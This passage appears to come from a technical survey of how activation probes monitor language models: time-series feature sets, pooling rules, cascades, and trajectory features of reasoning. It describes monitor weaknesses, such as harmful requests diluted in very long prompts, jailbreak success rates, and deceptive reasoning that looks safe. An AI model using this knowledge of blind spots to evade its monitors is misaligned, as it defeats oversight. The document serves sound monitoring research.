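Only the two features that use order can separate the answers, but eight tokens are far too few to trust the result. For an uncorrelated series the standard error of r(1) is about 1/√T, here 0.35, so both autocorrelations are within two standard errors of zero.

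### Seven sets side by side

Several other groups have published feature sets, each with its own emphasis. Henderson and Fulcher (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature Sets*, compared seven of them. They timed each set on random noise and got these results for series of 1,000 values:

| Set | Features | Emphasis | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hctsa | 7,730 | Methods from many disciplines | 16.5 |
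| tsfresh | 1,558 | Raw Fourier coefficients, autocorrelation, entropy | 2.53 |
| TSFEL | 390 | Spectrum and wavelets | 0.03 |
| tsfeatures | 62 | Trend, seasonality and changing volatility, as in economics | 6.18 |
| feasts | 43 | An updated version of tsfeatures | 0.47 |
| Kats | 40 | Mostly tsfeatures rewritten in Python, by Facebook | 0.06 |
| catch22 | 22 | A varied selection from hctsa | under 0.01 |

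The number of features depends on the software version and the length of the series. More recent versions of tsfresh compute 783 features, and more recent versions of TSFEL compute 156.

A large feature set can be highly redundant. Henderson and Fulcher computed the features in each set for 895 real and simulated time series, then counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of that set's variance. TSFEL's 390 features needed four components and catch22's 22 features needed 11, so by this measure the smaller set describes more distinct properties.

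"An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature Sets" also compares each feature with its closest match in every other set. The features of catch22 had an average correlation of 0.96 with their closest match in hctsa, as expected, since catch22 was selected from hctsa. For tsfresh the average was only 0.55, mainly because it lists raw Fourier coefficients that hctsa only summarizes. Those coefficients are poorly suited to text because the same coefficient measures different periods in answers of different lengths. The tenth coefficient measures a wave that repeats ten times over the whole series, so its period is 10 tokens in a 100-token answer and 200 tokens in a 2,000-token answer.

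An outlier detector uses distances between rows, so a small feature set needs to preserve those distances. *CompEngine* (2019) found a correlation of 0.77 between distances computed from catch22 and from all of hctsa. The smaller set therefore preserves most of the structure, but a series that looks unusual in one set can look ordinary in the other.

### Does the choice of set matter?

*Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) compared many time series classifiers on 112 datasets, each randomly split into training and test data 30 times. A random forest classified 79.5% of test cases correctly using catch22 features, and 79.9% using tsfresh features with irrelevant ones removed. Both beat the 75.6% achieved by the traditional benchmark, which finds the most similar training series after stretching and aligning the two.

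Leaving out the removal step and using a different kind of forest raised tsfresh to 85.5%, a much bigger gain than replacing 22 features with hundreds had given. The best method, an ensemble called HIVE-COTE 2 that combines several representations of a series, reached 89.1%. Catch22 had a higher AUROC than the filtered tsfresh (0.929 against 0.902). These results probably overstate catch22's performance a little, because Lubba and colleagues had selected its features on the same public archive.

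In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, Henderson and Fulcher (2026) compared six feature sets (all of the above except hctsa) on 124 problems with 30 splits each. They used the same form of logistic regression for every set to isolate the effect of the features. They rescaled every series first so that no set could win by using the mean or variance. For each problem, they used a statistical test to decide whether one set in each pair had won or the two had tied.

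Ties were by far the most common outcome. Henderson and Fulcher report that 85.3% of comparisons were ties, but their win rates for the top three sets imply at most about 78%, so one of those figures must be wrong. The largest set, tsfresh, did best, winning 29% of its comparisons. It beat catch22 on 48 of the 124 problems and tied on most of the rest.

The exceptions are more useful than the averages because they show which features a set lacks. On one simulated dataset, where the classes differed in the slope of a linear trend, Kats scored 65.7% while the other sets averaged 98.1%. Kats has a feature for how well a line fits but none for its slope. On another, where the classes differed in the order of upward and downward steps, Kats scored 55.1% and the others averaged 87.8%. Several of the other sets could separate these classes with the average of (x(t+1) − x(t))³, which is positive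 when a series rises in big jumps and falls in small ones. This average would also be positive for a probe score that jumps when a model starts to comply with an attack and then fades slowly.

Henderson and Fulcher also tested a baseline of 101 quantiles, which describe the distribution of values and ignore their order. This baseline beat all six feature sets on four problems. Anyone who reports that time series features detect deception should therefore also test the quantiles of the same scores.

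All these comparisons concern classification with labels. For anomaly detection, Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt (2026), in *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, slide a window along a series, compute features for each window and measure how unusual each value is:

Z(i, j) = |X(i, j) − m(j)| / MAD(j)

X(i, j) is feature j in window i, m(j) is the median of that feature over all windows, and MAD(j) is the median distance from m(j). The anomaly score of a window is the average of Z over its features. Medians make the method robust because a few extreme windows barely change them.

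Using ten simple features, such as the standard deviation, skewness and lag-1 autocorrelation, this method scored 0.529 on 350 test series. The score is a form of the area under the precision-recall curve that tolerates small errors in locating an anomaly, and a perfect detector gets 1. The best neural network without pretraining on other time series scored 0.45, and the best pretrained model scored 0.59. However, the feature-based method used labels from 48 other series to choose its features for each domain.

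Changing the list of candidate features moved the score by up to 0.226, while changing the selection method moved it by only 0.031. Of the lists tested, catch22 did worst. None of the ten hand-picked features measured level, so they failed on recordings of human activity, where the anomalies were shifts in level. When the researchers showed language models plots of example windows and asked for new features, the models proposed the mean, the median and similar measures for that domain. Adding the new features to the original ten raised the overall score to 0.588.

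This detector compares windows with other windows of the same series, so a language model monitor can use it to find the point where an answer changes. It would miss an answer that is deceptive from beginning to end, because the deceptive windows would set the median. To detect such an answer, the monitor would have to take the medians from other, normal texts.

### Short answers and thousands of channels

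Answers differ in length, and many are short. Lubba and colleagues point out that feature tables don't need series of equal length, and aeon's *Catch22*, a Python version, accepts unequal lengths according to its documentation. Padding short series with zeros, the usual alternative, would be a mistake here because many features would then mostly measure the amount of padding.

Some features need a minimum number of values, so they fail on short series. In the 2021 evaluation, 392 of tsfresh's features and 706 of hctsa's failed on series of length 100. In the 2026 comparison, Henderson and Fulcher had to drop 18 problems because some series were too short for at least one feature set.

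Other features return a number even when it means little. *Altered temporal scaling of semantic similarity fluctuations in psychosis* (2026) applies fluctuation analysis to short segments of speech, using windows from four values up to a quarter of the segment. In a 100-token answer, the windows would range from 4 to 25 tokens, less than a factor of ten, which is narrow for fitting a power law. The paper warns that one can fit an exponent, α, whether or not a power law holds, and it compares the power-law fit with other curves for each segment. A monitor that uses α should make the same comparison.

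The number of channels is a harder problem. Feature sets process one series at a time, so the number of columns grows in proportion to the number of series. *Evaluating ROCKET and Catch22 features for calf behaviour classification from accelerometer data* (2024) computed 24 features on eight series, which gave a manageable 192 columns. Using every dimension of every layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would give 437,248 series per text, or 9,619,456 columns with 22 features per series. At ten milliseconds per series, catch22 would take over an hour for one 1,000-token text. At the speed in the table above, hctsa would take 83 days.

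With so many columns, some will separate any two groups of texts by chance. Even if no column were related to deception, a test at the 5% level would pick out about 481,000 of them. The removal step in tsfresh tests each feature against the labels, then applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it keeps.

Corrections for multiple testing require more data than most activation studies have. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each column would need a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. If a study has 15 deceptive and 15 honest texts, there are 155,117,520 ways to divide them into two groups of 15, so the smallest p-value a two-sided rank test can give is 2/155,117,520, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. This is above the corrected threshold, so even a feature that is higher in every deceptive text than in any honest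 one would fail.

Reducing the activations to probe scores first keeps the feature table small. Three probes in each of two layers give six score series, and catch24 computes 24 features per series, so the table has 144 columns.

Even then, computing features separately for each series loses the relations between them. A deceptive agent might first show a rise in a score for "this step failed" and only later a rise in a score for "I am reporting success". Each score could look normal on its own. Feature sets for single series have no column for that, but other methods do. Middlehurst and colleagues describe signatures, which are built from ordered products of changes in different channels. The simplest kind that involves two channels is

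S(a, b) = Σ Δx_a(s) · Δx_b(t), summed over all s < t

where Δx is the change from one token to the next. If a tends to rise before b does, S(a, b) will be larger than S(b, a). *A feature-based information-theoretic approach for detecting interpretable, long-timescale pairwise interactions* (2024) uses catch22 features to detect interactions between pairs of series. Either approach is practical for a handful of probe scores. For all pairs of dimensions in one layer of V4-Pro, the formula above would give 51 million columns.

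### What people have tried on language models

No published study appears to have applied hctsa, catch22, tsfresh or a similar set to a language model's activations token by token. Some researchers have computed a few hand-built features from probe scores, and related studies use different data. *HALT* (2026) treats the probabilities of a model's output tokens as a time series to detect hallucinations, and adds five features of its own at each token. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) also uses output probabilities, but summarises each answer with averages, variances and three higher moments, which don't depend on the order of the tokens. The psychosis study uses a language model's hidden states and a standard time series feature, but it analyses human speech.

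Ugail and Howard (2026) made the closest attempt in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They recorded 32 randomly chosen dimensions in each of four layers while GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, generated 256 tokens. They did this 15 times under each of five conditions. In one, the model answered prompts that called for reasoning, and in another it repeated a word or phrase. The other three used the reasoning prompts but made the sampling very random, removed attention heads from the top four layers, or added noise to the weights of those layers.

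They computed two things from the 128 series. One was the exponent α from fluctuation analysis, with windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, averaged over all the series. The other was a measure across channels. They filtered each series to keep waves of about 7 to 20 tokens, found the phase θ_i(t) of each wave (where it is in its cycle) and computed

R(t) = |average over i of e^(iθ_i(t))|

R is 1 when all the waves move in step and close to 0 when their phases are evenly spread. The feature is the standard deviation of R over the text. An equally weighted combination of the two measures was higher for reasoning than for repetition, random sampling or the damaged models.

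This is some evidence that temporal features of activations change with what a model is doing, but it is weak support for using them in a detector. The conditions are easy to tell apart by reading the output. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the 15 runs in each condition are not fully independent, because they reused ten prompts. They also scored α by its closeness to 0.7, a value typical of recordings from awake human brains, though they say there is no principled reason to expect the same value in a transformer.

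The damaged models give the clearest evidence that the measure responds to the generated text. Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Higher layers can affect lower ones only through the tokens the model has already generated. The damage could therefore affect the recordings only by changing the text, and replaying that text through the undamaged model would produce the same activations in those four layers.

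## Pooling scores across tokens

The probes that AI companies run on real traffic use much simpler summaries than catch22. They score every token and then combine the scores with a pooling rule, such as an average or a maximum. A pooling rule is a time series feature, often the only one a monitor has, and the choice of rule can determine whether the monitor detects a harmful request.

### Seven rules

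Let z(t) be a probe's logit at token t of a text with T tokens. The simplest rule is the mean:

mean = (1/T) Σ z(t)

Averaging scores across tokens ignores their order. A harmful passage of fixed length affects the average less as the surrounding text grows, an effect known as dilution. With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so detectors that average activations use this rule too.

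The last-token rule keeps z(T) and drops the rest of the scores. Token order matters only for identifying the last token. The rule relies on attention having copied the relevant information to the end of the text, and the last activation has to hold more information as the text gets longer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for combining positions instead, because each activation holds the earlier context only in compressed form.

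The maximum, max z(t), also ignores token order. It avoids dilution, but each extra token is another chance for a high score to occur by chance. The highest of 100 independent scores from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 4.9 for a million scores. A threshold that suits short texts will therefore produce false alarms on long ones.

Two other rules smooth the scores before taking the maximum. One uses an exponential moving average:

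E(t) = α z(t) + (1 − α) E(t−1), with E(0) = 0

score = max E(t)

With α = 0.5, the newest four tokens hold 94% of the weight. The other uses a rolling mean over a window of w tokens:

R(t) = [z(t−w+1) + ... + z(t)] / w

score = max R(t)

Both rules depend on the order of the scores, because high scores have to be close together to produce a high average. The two eight-token answers from the previous section contain the same scores in different orders, and a three-token rolling mean peaks at 4.33 for the late rise and at 3 for the scattered scores. Length affects both rules as it affects the plain maximum, but smoothing reduces unusually high chance scores.

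An attention-weighted average learns which tokens to count:

A = Σ exp(q · y(t)) (v · y(t)) / Σ exp(q · y(t))

Here y(t) is the activation, sometimes after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector q sets each token's weight and v sets its score. A probe can have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results. Softmax pooling is a simpler version in which each token's weight is proportional to exp(z(t)/φ), where z(t) is its score. A large φ makes it behave like the mean and a small φ like the maximum. Neither version uses the order of the tokens. Since the weights add up to 1, adding a token reduces the weight of the others.

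To prevent that, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, replaced the weighted average with a maximum in each head h. They call the result MultiMax:

score = Σ_h max_t [v_h · y(t)]

In MultiMax, different heads can pick different tokens. The method ignores token order and avoids dilution, but like the plain maximum, it is sensitive to outlier scores. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 pooling rules, including one that averages only the tokens inside names.

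### A harmful passage and a noisy token

Suppose a 2,000-token text contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens, and a probe scores those tokens 1 and all others 0. The mean score is 20/2,000 = 0.01, while the maximum of a 10-token rolling mean is 1. The table compares this text with a harmless one of the same length in which a single unusual token scores 1 and all others score 0. It assumes that the harmful passage isn't at the end and that q · y(t) is 5 higher for tokens that score 1.

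| Rule | Harmful passage | One noisy token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential average (α = 0.5), then maximum | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maximum of 10-token rolling means | 1 | 0.1 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| MultiMax with one head | 1 | 1 |

The maximum gives both texts the same score. The mean can separate them in principle, but ordinary texts differ in their average score by far more than 0.01. Rolling means keep the passage's full score and reduce the odd token's score by 90%. The exponential average reduces the odd token's score by only half, so if that token scored 3 instead of 1, the average would reach 1.5 and the harmless text would rank above the harmful one.

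A smoothing window longer than the harmful passage dilutes its score again. For example, a 200-token window would give the passage a score of 0.1. Averaging also removes less noise when neighbouring scores are correlated. A 16-token window reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 25% of its original value, but only to 78% under the autoregressive process described earlier with r = 0.9.

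The attention-weighted average does well at 2,000 tokens, but the same passage in a text of 200,000 tokens would score only 0.015. For the passage to keep half the weight, q · y(t) would have to be higher in the passage than elsewhere by ln((T − 20)/20), which is 2.2 for a text of 200 tokens and 10.8 for one of a million. Training only on short texts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large gap.

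### Short conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared six of these rules on short texts, using the probes for high-stakes conversations described earlier. Their training examples had roughly 20 to 200 words, and their test conversations had at most 4,000 tokens. The probes scored finished texts, mostly user messages and dialogues, rather than answers still being generated.

The attention-weighted average, softmax pooling and the mean performed best, with similar results. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the 40-token rolling mean came close to the best rules only on a set of doctor–patient dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes usually requires the whole conversation, but that a few specific words may be enough in those dialogues.

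Their hand-written tests show both kinds of error. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". Conversely, its score for a request for instructions on harassing people fell when the request came after one for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. In another example, the attention probe gave "jammer" a high score but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", and classified the text as low-stakes.

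No pooling rule works best on every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in text. Using the last token's score worked best for environmental content, while using the maximum score across tokens worked best for social and governance content.

The pooling rule also has to match how the probe was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes on last-token activations, then scored every token and took the maximum. This was worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. This result doesn't show that the maximum is a bad rule, because the experiment didn't include probes fitted on all tokens.

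### Million-token prompts to Gemini

To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues built probes that monitor only the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and the short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts could reach a million tokens. Long attack prompts consisted mostly of code repositories, with a harmful request placed before the repositories, after them or just before the last one. Harmless long prompts combined code with an ordinary coding question.

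Every threshold was set on short prompts, so the results show how a monitor performs on texts much longer than those used to build it. The overall error in the table is a weighted average over nine test sets that gives the most weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
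| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, exponential average then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The attention probe missed only 9.98% of short attacks, so its failure is specific to long prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe the problem as overtriggering, but the probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks, as we would expect from dilution.

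The arithmetic is easy to see when the attention probe runs token by token. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only a running average and a running total of the weights:

A(t) = A(t−1) + β(t) [v · y(t) − A(t−1)]

β(t) = exp(q · y(t)) / Σ exp(q · y(s)), summed over s from 1 to t

This is an exponential moving average whose rate β(t) tends to shrink as the total grows. A harmful request that arrives after 900,000 tokens of code can therefore barely change the average.

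The rules that end in a maximum detected nearly all the long attacks, but most of them also raised many false alarms. With α = 0.5, the exponential average covers so few tokens that it behaves much like a plain maximum. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses ten attention heads to compute an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window, then takes the highest window. It kept the rates of missed attacks and false alarms low without any long training examples.

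Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, so attention pooling can handle long prompts. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the machines' memory. The new pooling rule is therefore mainly a less expensive alternative to training on suitable data. On open datasets where training and test texts came from the same source, plain attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling version 0.979.

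Dilution can also occur before pooling. *LongGuard* (2026) studied language models that read text as safety filters. As the context grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens of mostly harmless filler, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the unsafe passage was repeated throughout the text, its share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not cause the drop.

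### Smoothing an answer as it streams

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained a linear probe to stop answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe uses the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to score each output token as the model writes it, in the context of the user's input.

The difficulty is that their labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training, which counts every token equally, would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the logits over the last M = 16 tokens:

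z̄(t) = (1/M) Σ z(t−k), summed over k from 0 to M − 1

They also weighted each position's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = Σ u(t) · ℓ(y, σ(z̄(t)))

u(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ penalizes a predicted probability that is far from the label. With τ = 1, a position with an average logit of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score while barely increasing the loss. In a harmless exchange, the weighting puts most of the penalty on the highest scores, which would cause false alarms.

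Unlike softmax pooling, these weights combine losses during training, not scores during use. During use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to jailbreak the model. They cut the texts off at 20,000 tokens and set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and the two together worked best. The best window was around 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Training on the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far, also did worse.

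*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, argues that this training still lets a few words decide the outcome. This is a problem in expert conversations about biology, where sensitive terms are common and harmless. The researchers therefore train on the average score of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, which is meant to require agreement between several parts of the text. They also penalize uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a 1% false positive rate, the combined method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

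However, the formula doesn't strictly require separate pieces of evidence, because the windows overlap and the top eight can all come from one stretch of 23 tokens. A single noisy token appears in 16 windows, so if the scores around it are 0, it contributes as much to the average of the top eight as to the highest one. The gain may come from spreading learning over more tokens. On chemical weapons, with Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the pooling raised the score from 78.9% to 81.0% on a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. This difference is within the variation between runs.

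### Combining a probe with a language model

All three groups also tested a cascade, in which a probe scores every case and passes some to a language model that costs more to run. The groups differ in which cases they pass on.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases whose initial scores were closest to the median to a second model, then averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read 40% of the cases, the cascade did as well as that model did on all of them. Choosing cases near the median is a sensible way to find uncertain ones when half the test set is positive. In real traffic, nearly everything is harmless, so the cases near the median would be ordinary harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this selection method for deployment.

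Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts scoring below the lower threshold are accepted, those above the upper one are flagged, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. One such cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, but the error bars are wide and most overlap.

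Anthropic's system escalates every exchange whose probe score exceeds a threshold. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the logit of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining them helps because their errors partly differ. In a trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

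The new system needed about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's earlier classifier, which read every exchange. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic cuts computation by a factor of about 18, and a more efficient classifier probably explains much of the remaining reduction. The earlier classifier refused slightly fewer queries, 0.038%. In some 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, people found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

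A cascade can correct the probe's false alarms, but it can't recover a case that the probe never passes on. Dilution is therefore particularly harmful, because the mean or attention-weighted score for a harmful request in a very long prompt falls below the lower threshold, where the probe decides alone.

### How long a memory do these results support?

The useful windows were 10 tokens for Gemini and about 16 for Claude, roughly the length of a clause or a short sentence. Smoothing helps at this scale, which is evidence that high scores from harmful content tend to come in runs, while many false ones are isolated. Token order therefore carries some information, but only over short distances. The maximum over all windows doesn't depend on whether the highest one came early or late, whether the score had been rising, or how the other windows were arranged, so these experiments can't show that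 trends or timing over hundreds of tokens matter.

Even the evidence for short windows is mixed. When Kramár et al. took their selected probe, trained with rolling windows, and used it with MultiMax, which ignores token order, the overall error was 2.50% instead of 2.64%, a statistical tie. With 20 heads instead of ten, however, the windows reduced false alarms on long prompts from 6.53% to 1.0%. He et al. found that token-by-token probes had less of an advantage on general high-stakes texts of about 300 tokens than on weapons-related exchanges of about 3,000, but the datasets also differed in how precisely they defined harm.

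Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, monitored both users' requests and the model's assistance in long agent sessions. Probes and language models both became less accurate as more text preceded the passage being judged. They caution that the content also differed, so length may not be the cause. Their recurrent probe, which learns what information to retain, was best at locating harm within a session but about equal to the other leading probes at deciding whether a session contained any.

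The most obvious use for long-range features is detecting attacks that build up over several turns. The selected Gemini probe missed 26% of these, compared with 9% of short attacks. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help as much as a better summary of the series. He et al. report that long, legitimate conversations between experts can also keep a probe's score high for a sustained period. Short-range smoothing will not remove false alarms of this kind.

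## Features of a probe's trajectory through the reasoning

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) computed 55 features that can show whether a probe's score climbed, fell or settled over hundreds of tokens, which a window of 10 or 16 tokens is too short to show. Their paper is the closest test so far of whether the shape of a score series helps a monitor. They studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their monitor uses the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer will be harmful or, for a math problem, wrong.

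The text of the reasoning can mislead. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. Language models that read the reasoning to predict harm had AUROCs between 66 and 88 on a scale of 100. For every model, the best probe scored above 93.

### From activations to a trajectory

The probe uses 12 or 14 layers, skipping every other one. In each layer ℓ, a small neural network φ turns the activation at each token into 256 numbers, and the probe keeps the highest value that each number has reached so far:

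u(ℓ, t) = max φ(h(ℓ, i)), over i from 1 to t, separately for each of the 256 entries

s(ℓ, t) = w_ℓ · u(ℓ, t) + b_ℓ

p(t) = σ(Σ α_ℓ s(ℓ, t) + c), summed over the layers

Training determines φ, the weights w and α, and the constants b and c. The series p(1), ..., p(T) is the probe trajectory. At the last token, the maximum covers the whole text, so p(T) is the output of an ordinary max-pooled static probe, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues use as their baseline.

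The entries of u can only rise, but p can fall because some weights are negative. Suppose one entry responds to dangerous requests and has a weight of 1, while another responds to refusals and has a weight of −1. The score rises when the request appears and falls when the model starts to refuse. If the model then starts to comply, the refusal entry stays at its maximum, so the score can rise again only if an entry with a positive weight reaches a new maximum.

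This produces smooth trajectories, but it also affects their shape regardless of the text. If an entry's values were independent from token to token, the chance of a new record at token t would be 1/t, which is 10% at the tenth token and 0.1% at the thousandth. Trajectories therefore tend to move early and settle later, and any measure of volatility partly counts new records.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues chose pooled scores because single-token scores jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the maximum averaged an AUROC of 92.5, the mean 91.3 and the last token 72.0. An earlier version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* had reported that average pooling performed close to random. Rounding caused that result, because the average-pooling probe compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, in a number format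 whose neighbouring values are 8 to 16 apart at that size.

The probe and the final classifier are trained on different data. To train the probe, the researchers put conversations from a labelled dataset into a template that ends with "The above content is" and recorded the activations. This training data includes none of the model's own reasoning. The final classifier, a random forest, is trained on the trajectories of real reasoning, labelled by what the model went on to do.

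### Six groups of features

The researchers split each trajectory into a prompt part, q(1) to q(M), and a reasoning part, p(1) to p(N), and computed six groups of features. Suppose, for example, that the prompt ends with a score of 0.6 and the six reasoning tokens score 0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Group | One of its features | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall statistics | Final score relative to the peak | p(N) / max p(t) | 0.33 |
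| Shape and trend | Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak | max over t of [max p(i) for i ≤ t, minus p(t)] | 0.6 |
| Thirds | Change from the first third to the second | mean of second third − mean of first third | −0.4 |
| Prompt boundary | Jump when the reasoning starts | p(1) − q(M) | 0.2 |
| Signal processing | Longest run of scores above 0.7 | count of consecutive tokens | 2 |
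| Landmarks | Position of the peak | (token with the highest score) / N | 0.33 |

The shape group also includes a recovery ratio. If D is the maximum drawdown and t* is the token where it occurs, then

recovery = [max p(t) for t ≥ t*, minus p(t*)] / D

In the example this is (0.4 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.17, so the score rose back by about a sixth of its earlier drop. Another feature in this group is the variance of the "acceleration", p(t+2) − 2p(t+1) + p(t). The signal-processing group includes the lag-1 autocorrelation, the number of peaks and the mean-crossing rate, which is how often the score crosses its average.

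Several of the 55 features, such as the mean, the median, the variance and the share of tokens above 0.7, do not depend on the order of the scores. Another feature, the final score p(N), is the static probe's output. A classifier with all 55 features could therefore beat the static probe without using token order.

### Large gains where the static probe is weak

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a harmfulness probe on each of four datasets and tested each probe on all four. They did this for seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which gives 112 cases.

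| AUROC of static probe | Cases | Average gain from trajectory features | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | 21.7 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | 6.8 | 22 | 0 |
| 80 or more | 49 | 0.0 | 17 | 14 |

The gain averages about 8.4 points over all 112 cases, but more than half of the total gain comes from the two Gemma models. They gained 15.8 and 17.3 points on average, compared with 2.8 to 6.5 for the other five models. The cases also share models and test sets, so they are not independent.

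The trajectory classifier's gain over the static probe is largest where the static probe is weakest, partly for arithmetic reasons. On the dataset Aegis, with the probe and the classifier both trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix, the static probe's AUROC ranged from 30.7 to 87.5 across the seven models, while the trajectory classifier's stayed between 78.6 and 86.3. When the classifier's scores hardly vary and the probe's vary a lot, the gain will always be large where the probe scores lowest. The classifier's consistency is the more useful finding, because someone who deploys a monitor on new data usually doesn't know whether the static probe is one of the bad ones.

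These gains don't depend on the particular 55 features. When the researchers ran catch22 on the probe's scores, it came within 0.7 points of the hand-built features for every model on WildGuardMix's own test set. On Aegis, it was 0.6 to 2.9 points better for five models and practically equal for the other two.

They also trained a small convolutional network, which learns its own patterns from the trajectory. It stretches or shrinks each trajectory to 512 points, applies filters that span 5, 21 and 51 points, and combines the results by mean and maximum. A second input marks where the reasoning starts. According to the main text, the hand-built features predict behaviour more accurately, but the differences are small. On Aegis the network scored 80.3 for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, compared with 80.3 and 81.0 for the features. The largest gap was 3.4 points, for the Llama model. The network's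 input includes both the level of the scores and their order, so we can't tell from its results which of the two matters.

### How much of the gain is recalibration

For Gemma-4-12B on Aegis, the static probe's AUROC was 30.7. The probe therefore ranked cases backwards, and multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 69.3 without any time series features.

The trajectory classifier reached 93.3 after the researchers fitted it on training data from Aegis, 62.6 points above the static probe. But the static probe ranks Aegis cases backwards, and anyone with Aegis labels would notice this and could reverse it. The gain over the reversed probe is 24.0 points, which is still large.

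Sign reversal is a weaker explanation when the classifier has no labels from Aegis. A classifier fitted on WildGuardMix still scored 80.2 on Aegis for this model. The static probe had ranked cases correctly on WildGuardMix's own test set, with an AUROC of 86.2, so the classifier would not have learned to reverse the final score from that training data. It must have used other features whose relation to the labels also held on Aegis. For Gemma-4-31B, reversal would raise the static probe only from 46.2 to 53.8, while the classifier reached 83.5. Reversing both Gemma probes would reduce the average gain on Aegis over the seven models from 15.7 points to 9.1.

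The larger problem is that the trajectory classifier gets better labels than its baseline. It learns from what each model actually did after reasoning, while the static probe has only seen conversations in a template. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained static probes on the models' own reasoning and behaviour, although they don't compare these directly with the trajectory classifier. Averaging their results on WildGuardMix's test set over the seven models gives:

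| Monitor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Static probe trained on templates | 91.8 |
| Static probe trained on the models' own reasoning and behaviour | 96.0 |
| Trajectory classifier on top of the template probe | 96.4 |

On this test set, a static probe with the same kind of labels does almost as well as the trajectory features. For the Llama model it does better, scoring 97.1 against 94.8. The paper does not make this comparison on Aegis, where the gains are larger, so trajectory features may still help more under distribution shift.

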